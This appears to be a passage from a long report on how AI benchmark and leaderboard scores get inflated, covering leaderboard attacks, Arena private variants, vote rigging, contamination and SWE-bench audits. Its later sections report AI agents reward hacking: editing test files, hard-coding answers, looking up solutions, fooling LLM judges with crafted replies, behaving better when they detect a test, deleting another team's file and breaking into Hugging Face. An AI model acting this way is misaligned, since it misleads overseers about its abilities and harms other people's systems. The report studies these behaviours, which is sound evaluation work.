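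The strong form of Goodhart's law applies unless this gap, or error, has a thinner tail than the goal. Maier and colleagues consider a thinner tail unlikely for general-purpose systems, because the objective leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained and errors can grow in any of them, so they see the strong form as a plausible default. Since nobody can tell in advance where optimisation starts to do harm, they call for a limit on it. Their main worry is that developers will otherwise lose control of such systems, but the same reasoning applies to a developer who trains a model to do well on a benchmark.

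The assumption about tails is the weakest part of the argument. Maier and colleagues can't measure the tail of the gap, because by their own account nobody can write down the true goal. That doesn't imply the tail is heavy, and neither does having many sources of error, since many small, independent errors add up to something close to a normal distribution. A heavy tail requires that a single error can occasionally be much larger than the rest, or that many errors occur together. This may be true of general-purpose AI, but Maier and colleagues don't show that it is.

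Tail thickness alone also doesn't determine how optimisation affects the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the error depends on the goal and has a much heavier tail. Optimisation drove the goal down to its minimum, as expected, but faster when the error's tail was lighter. The theorems are therefore a good reason to watch for a breaking point, but they can't show that a particular benchmark has one.

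### A race between developers

The tail results treat optimisation as selection from a fixed set of candidates, but developers also respond to each other. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. In the standard economic version, described in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), one company sets its output before its competitors do, so it has to anticipate their reactions. In the leaderboard version, the benchmark's designer moves first by choosing how to test the models. The developers then all decide at once how much benchmark-specific training to do.

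Each model has a fixed capability, which the developers know but the designer doesn't. Extra training raises a model's score without changing its capability, and

developer's payoff = reward for rank − cost of effort

Chen and colleagues assume that a more capable model scores higher for the same effort, that returns to effort diminish, and that each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. They also assume that catching up doesn't get easier for a weaker model as the target score rises.

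They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would do better by changing only its own. If one exists, the ranking is correct and nobody does any extra training. The developer of the weakest model gains nothing from extra training that doesn't move it up a place, so it does none. The developer above it can then stay ahead without any, and the same reasoning applies up to first place.

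But there may be no equilibrium. Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place nothing, and the developer of the weaker of two models can overtake the other by spending 4. It does so and comes out 6 ahead. Its rival can then retake first place with a little training of its own. The weaker developer now either spends more or gives up. If it gives up, the leader's spending is wasted, so the leader stops too, and the weaker developer has a reason to start again. In general, no equilibrium exists if any developer can overtake the model directly above for less than the higher place is worth. (Two passages in the paper blame small differences in reward, but the theorem implies the opposite.)

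On this account, the main danger is an endless race rather than a stable but wrong ranking. Races are most likely when scores are close together, which happens when a benchmark has become too easy or is so hard that every model does badly. The incentive is concentrated on first place in a winner-take-all contest, and around tenth place if the top ten all get the same reward.

Chen and colleagues estimated how much extra training one model would need to overtake another, using five models from the Qwen2.5 family and treating size as a stand-in for capability. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, 18 further training steps were enough to change the ranking. The designer can respond by giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. Once each model had trained for 3,000 steps, a developer would need an estimated 384,668 more to change the ranking.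 The increase shows the effect of diminishing returns, but the exact figure isn't reliable because it extends a curve fitted to 3,000 steps to more than 100 times that length.

The theory covers only equilibria in which each developer settles on a definite amount of effort, though a game without one may have an equilibrium in which developers choose at random. It also leaves out noisy scores and uncertainty about rivals. Nobody has measured what a place on a leaderboard is worth to a company, so it's unclear how many real benchmarks meet the condition for a race. Because the theory treats capability as fixed, the only harm to developers it includes is wasted effort. In the multitask model, training for the benchmark can also crowd out other work. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) moves in that direction by modelling developers that divide costly resources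 among several capabilities and differ in how well they turn resources into results.

### When optimising a score works

People use Goodhart's law to make at least three different claims: that scores rise faster than the property they are meant to measure, that scores become worse at telling systems apart, and that the property itself declines. The first two can be true while the property improves.

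In the example where property and error both have a variance of 1, the correlation between score and property is 0.71 across all systems. Among the top 1% by score, it is only 0.30, so the score is a poor guide to which of these systems is best. But their average on the property is 1.9 standard deviations above the overall average, so choosing one of them is still much better than choosing at random from all systems. Selection alone produces this pattern, without any gaming, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call it benign.

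Whether a score is a good target depends largely on the easiest way to raise it. If that is to build a better system, the score rises together with the property it is meant to measure. The ImageNet contest seems to have worked like this for years, since methods that raised ImageNet scores also brought gains on ImageNot. In the model by Chen and colleagues, developers also don't game the score if overtaking a rival takes at least as much effort as the higher place is worth. A benchmark that is easy to game can therefore stay informative until a higher place becomes valuable enough to justify the effort.

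A target can also help by drawing attention to neglected work, as in the top half of the multitask table. Even a target that distorts priorities may be beneficial if it makes people work harder. A team that doubled its effort to 20 units and put 18 of them into measured work would produce a value of √(18 × 2) = 6, compared with 5 for a team that split 10 units evenly. Its score would be 18 instead of 5, which greatly exaggerates the improvement, but the system would still be better.

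## How have competitors climbed a leaderboard without a better system?

It is sometimes easier to gain a place by exploiting the contest than by improving the system. Competitors have submitted more entries than the rules allowed, and they have published only the best of many results. Where the public votes, someone could also cast votes to favour a particular system.

### Climbing by guesswork

In many contests, entrants can see the test items but not the correct answers. They submit their own answers and receive a score. Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, uses part of the test set for a public leaderboard during the contest and the rest for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed that an entrant can climb the public leaderboard without learning anything about the task.

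Suppose each item has two possible answers. The entrant submits many lists of random answers and keeps those that score above 50%. For each item, the entrant then picks the most common answer among those lists, and submits the result.

This works because each score gives a little information about the hidden answers. A random list that scores 50.6% has slightly more right answers than wrong ones. The entrant can't tell which ones are right, but taking the majority answer for each item across hundreds of such lists mostly cancels out their random mistakes, and the small surplus of right answers adds up. Blum and Hardt prove that with k random lists and n scored items, the final entry's error rate has a two-thirds probability of being below 1/2 by at least a constant times √(k/n). The result that Dehghani and colleagues cite grows at the same rate.

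Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 items, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. At that size, taking the majority answer from the better half of 1,000 random lists should give a public score of about 61%. The same entry would score about 50% on the other 8,000 items, because the entrant has had no feedback on them. The final ranking would reveal the trick, but the public leaderboard would show steady progress.

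A score of 61% won't beat a good system, but an entrant who already has a good system could use the same kind of feedback to improve its score on the items that are hardest for it. Blum and Hardt also looked at a real Kaggle contest, with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams, and found little sign of inflated public scores. The attack is therefore better evidence that a leaderboard can be gamed this way than that entrants usually do it.

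Limiting the number of submissions slows the attack only if each competitor has one account. Multiple accounts also weaken the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own defence, which shows a new score only if it clearly beats the competitor's previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of test items needed to keep the Ladder accurate grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds.

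### Baidu's thirty accounts

The ImageNet contest allowed two submissions a week to its test server. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese internet company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit allowed fewer than 50 submissions. The team submitted more than 40 times during one five-day period in March.

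On 11 May, Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58% on a test set that the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test* puts at 100,000 images. AIwire (2015) compares this rate with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, both from February, and with an earlier Baidu result of 5.98%. The organisers noticed the extra submissions three days after the new result. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's and asked it to stay out of the contest and off the test server for 12 months. The request covered every ImageNet task, because the tasks share some data. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. Baidu then fired the scientist responsible, according to the South China Morning Post article.

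The organisers said that extra submissions let a team pick the best of many very similar systems and use the test data to decide which methods to develop further.

The first advantage is easy to estimate. On 100,000 images, chance typically shifts an error rate of about 4.6% by 0.07 percentage points. If a team submitted 200 equally good systems whose chance errors were independent, the luckiest system's measured error rate would be about 0.18 points too low. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points, so luck could account for much of it, though less if the systems made mostly the same mistakes. Luck explains little of the drop from 5.98% to 4.58%. The second advantage is harder to estimate, because a method that a team chose using the test data may also be better on other images.

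### Llama 4 and the 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena allows developers to test unreleased models under anonymous labels, so a developer that wants many attempts doesn't need extra accounts.

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one called Maverick reached second place on Arena. Voters had compared a different version from the one people could download, so people who used the leaderboard to choose a model were looking at the wrong model's score. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, announced that it would add the downloadable version and promised to update its policy.

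Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues at Cohere and several universities and research institutes published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Cohere competes on Arena, and the study began after one of its models seemed to be getting too few battles. The researchers combined several data sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers.

Arena left private tests out of the data it released, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to name their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts depend on the models identifying themselves correctly. The period also included the run-up to Llama 4, so the counts are weak evidence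 of how often Meta tests at other times.

Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. In its published reply, Arena said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many models as Arena had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That comparison leaves out Meta and Google, the two heaviest users in the study. Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests its existing rules had not made this clear.

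### How much does picking the best variant add?

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the one with the highest score. Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so it will be somewhat too high or too low by chance. After 3,000 votes per variant, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is about 6.3 Arena points. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors, or roughly 13 points, above the true value.

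| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain, so a limit of ten would reduce it only slightly.

In its reply, Arena disputes a claim that private testing can add more than 100 points. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the original simulation, Arena mainly objects that the researchers drew scores from a bell curve and that the result depended entirely on how wide they made it.

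In the revised paper, a simulation that generates battles and fits ratings to them gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. One of the paper's summary boxes still has the old figure of about 100 points for 10 variants.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about the variants. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points, using an approximation that slightly overestimates the gain. The exact value is about 14, close to Arena's 11. Singh and colleagues get their larger figures by assuming that some variants really are better than others.

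If 50 variants had true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, the one with the highest measured score would score about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points would reflect a real difference in how much Arena's voters like it, and only about 4 would be luck. More votes would remove only the part due to luck.

Arena considers it a benefit that developers can test several variants and choose which to publish, because a good benchmark should help them find their best model. That is a fair defence of the score as a measure of what Arena's voters prefer. The complaint about fairness remains, since a developer that tests only one variant has to publish whatever score it gets. The chosen variant also may not be better at anything else. Maverick, for example, was customised for the voters.

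Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals, which overlapped. The revised paper includes them. A gap of 17 points is about what chance would produce at that number of votes. The experiment shows that chance can move a model several places where scores are close, but it doesn't show a fault in Arena's calculations.

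They then submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is about twice what chance would typically produce, so it is moderate evidence of a real difference. A company that relied only on its internal tests could easily have released the lower-scoring variant.

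### Who gets the questions

Every Arena battle sends a user's question to two models, and developers that run their own models can collect all the questions those models receive. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules, developers that tested private models also received up to 20% of the votes.

Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weights models shared 29.7%. Another 41 models, which they class as fully open-source because their licences are more permissive, shared 8.9%.

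Arena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8%, which it took to be the share of data that went to all open models, and gave 40.9% as the correct one. The figures differ mostly because the 8.8% left out open-weights models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. With those models included, the revised paper's figure is 38.6%. Arena was right that 8.8% is badly misleading as a figure for all open models. But the data were still concentrated, since Google and OpenAI alone received about as much as all 124 open models combined.

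This is partly because Arena showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of the battles that Singh and colleagues sampled, while the start-up Reka peaked at 3.3%. Each daily rate is rough because it comes from only 100 to 150 battles. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

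Past questions are useful partly because some are asked again. Of the questions sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% were sent to them again word for word in January 2025. To estimate how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and had GPT-4o judge their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

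| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model improved on Arena's kind of question but not in general.

Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the 112% is not a gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But as the example of answer length and automatic graders showed, the correlation may not hold once people train for the test. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, so it is also a poor check on whether the model became more helpful in conversation. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps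 with Arena-like questions, but it doesn't show how many places a model would rise on the leaderboard or that the training would be of no benefit to users elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. They included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Retirement can distort a ranking when users' questions change. A model that left early keeps a rating based on the old questions, and its old results still affect the ratings of the models it played. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others.

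### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also planned to label a new model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025 for any publicly released model that had first been tested anonymously, with no stated minimum number of variants.

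The table compares the study's five main recommendations with the policy that Arena last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the developer, who can withdraw an unreleased model. Once a test of a public model starts, it runs to the end |
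| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, subject to Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena can retire models for reasons such as a newer version or better, cheaper rivals, with no quotas by licence |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty in the ranking fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with more battles for new and leading ones |
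| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The policy also addresses what happened with Maverick. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

Developers can therefore still test many variants and publish one, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version of the policy that also covers AI agents, allows this too. The preliminary tag addresses the part of the gain that comes from luck. A 13-point excess from 3,000 votes falls to between 6 and 7 points after another 3,000 votes, even if Arena keeps the old ones. But readers can't learn from the tag how many variants the developer tried, so they can't estimate the excess themselves. Fresh votes also don't remove the gain from choosing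 the variant that Arena's voters like best.

### Manipulated votes

Someone could also raise a model's rank by voting dishonestly. The answers are anonymous to guard against this, but models have recognisable styles. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers at Google and four universities found that simple software could usually pick out a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated the effect of dishonest votes on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes.

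Moving a top-five model up or down one place took fewer than 1,000 votes in six of eight cases, and 3,125 in the hardest. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Models near the bottom had fewer votes to outweigh, so the lowest-ranked one rose four places with only 381. The analysis by Huang and colleagues involved only two votes because they removed existing votes chosen for their influence, whereas an attacker has to add new votes to whatever battles come up.

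An attacker would also need many more battles than votes, because the target model rarely appears. In the simulation, lifting the fifth-placed model to first took about 206,000 battles, which would give a defender many chances to notice. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a more efficient approach, also tested on about 1.7 million past votes. The target model appears in only about 1% of battles, but Arena calculates all the ratings together, so votes on other models can change its rating too. With this approach, a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

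Both results come from simulations, so neither shows that anyone has manipulated the real leaderboard. The Google and university researchers reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024, and they worked together on defences. Arena already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding logins. When the study came out in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases its data.

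## How have test scores risen without a matching rise in skill?

Developers can game a leaderboard with extra accounts and private variants, but a score can also mislead when a developer enters one system, once, and follows every rule. This is because a system can pass test items without the skill they are meant to measure. It may have seen the answers in its training data or practiced that type of task heavily. Its work may satisfy the grader without doing what the task asks. An AI agent may also look up an answer during the test instead of working it out. A developer could arrange any of these on purpose, but they all happen without anyone planning them.

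### Memorised answers

Language models learn from large collections of web pages and code, which often include published benchmarks. Contamination is therefore likely unless developers filter out the test items. *Gaperon* analysed contamination as a deliberate strategy, but it can also result from carelessness.

A simple formula shows how much it can add. If a model can solve a share p of the tasks unaided and has memorised the answers to a share c, and the memorised tasks are no easier than the rest, then

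score = p + c(1 − p)

Memorising test answers raises the scores of weak models most. A model that could solve 30% of the tasks scores 47.5% if it has memorised a quarter of the answers, while one that could solve 90% rises only to 92.5%. Memorisation can also put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. A model that could solve 60% of the tasks and has memorised a quarter of the answers scores 70%, ahead of one that scores 68% without memorising any.

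Outsiders rarely know c, but Riddell, Ni and Cohan got some idea of the effect in 2024 with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that they found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the exercises most like their training data and on those least like it. Some of the gap may have another cause, since exercises that often appear on the web are probably also more routine.

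### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is a benchmark that AI companies had used for 18 months to advertise their models. SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects into tasks. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change. Tests hidden from the model then check whether the change fixes the problem without breaking anything else.

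Some of these tests rejected correct work, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one. It kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It wasn't clear whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the description. For example, one task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another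 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described, as in a task whose description covered only one of the three bugs tested.

These faults make scores too low, so they aren't gaming. The 59.4% applies only to a sample of tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The sample is also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because lenient tests let a model pass.

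Faulty tests matter to gaming when a model can pass them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled roughly which version of Django, a popular web framework, had introduced the parameter. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered it too, so such a pass doesn't necessarily come from a memorised answer. But the 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months.

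OpenAI then tested for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each task. All three reproduced parts of some fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the description and the corrected line of code.

This could happen without anyone cheating, because the 12 projects are ordinary training material for a coding model. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It argued that further gains mostly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The examples prove that the models had seen some answers, but OpenAI did not say how many tasks were affected, so readers have to take its broader claim partly on trust.

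### SWE-Bench Pro lasts five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks from both public and private projects. The same questioning found far fewer memorised details, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. On the 731 public tasks, leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, reports a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

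| Fault | What happens | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | Correct work fails because it differs in an unstated detail | Lower |
| Underspecified description | The tests require something that a model could not reasonably infer | Lower |
| Misleading description | The text points towards the wrong behaviour | Lower |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete work passes | Higher |

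The agents found low-coverage tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4%. That leaves 23% to 25% of tasks with faults that mostly push scores down. If no model could pass any of those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77%. The best models reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of those tasks by studying the surrounding code, guessing well or remembering.

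On these figures, lenient tests are too rare to explain much of a 57-point rise. Most of the rise probably came from better models and from more training on this kind of task.

Memorisation may also have raised scores. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk on the model's SWE-Bench Pro score because of evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI also didn't publish which tasks it had found broken, so others can't rescore models on the sound ones.

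### Practice on the type of task

A model can get better at a kind of test without seeing the items in it. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on Arena's questions, for example, and its score on ArenaHard rose. A developer can produce such gains deliberately by training a model on thousands of exercises in a benchmark's format. They can also occur because newer training data contain more exercises in that format.

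Practice is hard to classify because it's also how people acquire skills. A model that has trained on many bug reports may really be better at fixing bugs. The score misleads if the gain disappears on work that looks different from the practice material. It also misleads if a comparison of two models mostly shows which one practised more, so some researchers give every model the same practice before comparing them.

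### Work that satisfies the grader

Many benchmarks of open-ended answers use a language model as the judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that such a judge can give high scores to a reply that doesn't answer the question. They submitted the same reply to every question. Its text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which disrupted the judging. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a system's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the reply had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%. The automatic judge on MT-bench gave it 9.55 out of 10.

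Anyone who read the reply would have seen that it was useless. A milder version of the trick, hidden in otherwise reasonable answers, would be harder to spot.

Agent benchmarks often use programs rather than a judge's opinion to score work, for example by running tests on the finished code, but this hasn't made them secure. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a program built to exploit the scoring software got 100% on six agent benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on an eighth, without solving a single task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley paper, sorts past incidents by eight recurring flaws in how people build such benchmarks.

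People designed those attacks. The bigger change since the work by Zheng and colleagues is that models now exploit graders unprompted, which researchers call reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI testing group METR, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR found that the models could tell that the user didn't want this and disavowed such methods when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR figures showing reward hacking in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

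In the simplest cases, an agent passes the tests without solving the problem. The programming tasks in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) let an agent do this by writing code that returns the expected answers for the known test cases, or by editing the test files. A language model was very good at detecting the cheating in clear cases. So although a strange reply can fool a language model used as a judge, the judge is still useful for reading a record of what an agent did.

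Reinforcement learning can explain how this happens even when the developer is honest. A model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including any cheating that did. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. It also compared two related DeepSeek models and found much more exploitation in the one trained mainly through reinforcement learning.

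A grader's quirks can also raise scores without a matching rise in skill. MIRI describes a case at OpenAI in which an automatic grader used in training gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, and later models trained on its answers picked up the habit.

### Agents that look up the answer

An agent with web access can often find a published solution, and agents can sometimes find solutions without the web. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified discovered agents searching a project's version history, which contained information about later changes to the code. NIST counts such shortcuts as cheating whether or not the instructions prohibited them, and it doesn't try to determine what the model understood.

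Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. Several use Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. NIST built a tool to search the records of its past evaluations and found four cases of models using online solutions to Cybench puzzles, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. An audit called Meerkat found cheating in 3.4% of successful attempts.

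The security company Dreadnode reported a much higher figure. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. They gave each agent web access and checked every record for cheating with a language-model judge and a pattern-matching program, with a human reviewing disputed cases. When the instructions did not mention cheating, the agents passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%), but 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Without them, the pass rate falls to 26.1%.

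The 15-point difference may overstate how much cheating inflated the scores, because an agent that looked up an answer might have been able to find it unaided. When Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with a stern warning that listed the forbidden shortcuts, many models solved more puzzles properly.

| Model | Passes, no warning | Of these, without cheating | Passes without cheating, stern warning |
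|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 16 |
| All 22 models | 210 | 132 | 174 |

With a milder warning, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles without cheating, one more than it had passed when it was free to cheat. Across all the models, the rate of proper solutions under the stern warning was 34.4%, which suggests that the original 41.5% was inflated by about seven points rather than fifteen. The true inflation could be higher, because the puzzles come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024 and a model may have memorised some of the published solutions. A record of its actions wouldn't necessarily reveal that.

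Kouremetis and colleagues report higher rates of cheating than earlier audits, partly because the studies count it differently. The 0.3% they quote for NIST is a share of all records, and the nearest equivalent in their own study is 15% (78 cheated passes out of 506 attempts). The nearest equivalent to Meerkat's 3.4% is 37.1%. Both rates are still far higher than those in the earlier audits. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute this partly to their broader definition of cheating, which includes searching the test environment for the flag, and partly to the lack of any instruction against it. They also tested newer models than NIST did.

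Instructions seem to affect cheating a great deal. In the Dreadnode study, the share of attempts with any cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% with no warning to 18.6% with the mild warning and 8.5% with the stern one. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose tasks have clear rules, tested five models 475 times each and found rates in the same range. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 cheated in 56.5% of Dreadnode's attempts with no warning but 8.7% with the stern one, so the two studies contradict each other less than they appear to.

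Agents can go much further than searching the web. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from Gray Swan, which also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker's reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

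*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the best few models means little, but the gap between them and the worst is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan's test and the Dreadnode study measure different things, so the low rates don't show that cheating has declined since that study. Gray Swan's scenarios include harmful shortcuts that don't involve looking up answers. In one, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using. Comparisons within the tracker are more informative. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged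 from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports less reassuring figures from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Benchmarks usually test agents separately, so these results apply more to teams of agents than to published scores, but they also show that the setting strongly affects the rate of cheating.

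A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a low rate of cheating on a recognisable honesty test may not carry over to a coding benchmark.

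Like other benchmark scores, a cheating rate depends on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on peralice's tasks, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's. Fable 5.2 averaged about 10% on peralice's tasks, with almost no cheating in most environments. It also exploited a weak grader in a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a component of the Intelligence Index. The model tailored its code to the test data and did much of the work outside the function that the test measured. Fable 5.2 may not do this on the published version of the task, because peralice had raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly.

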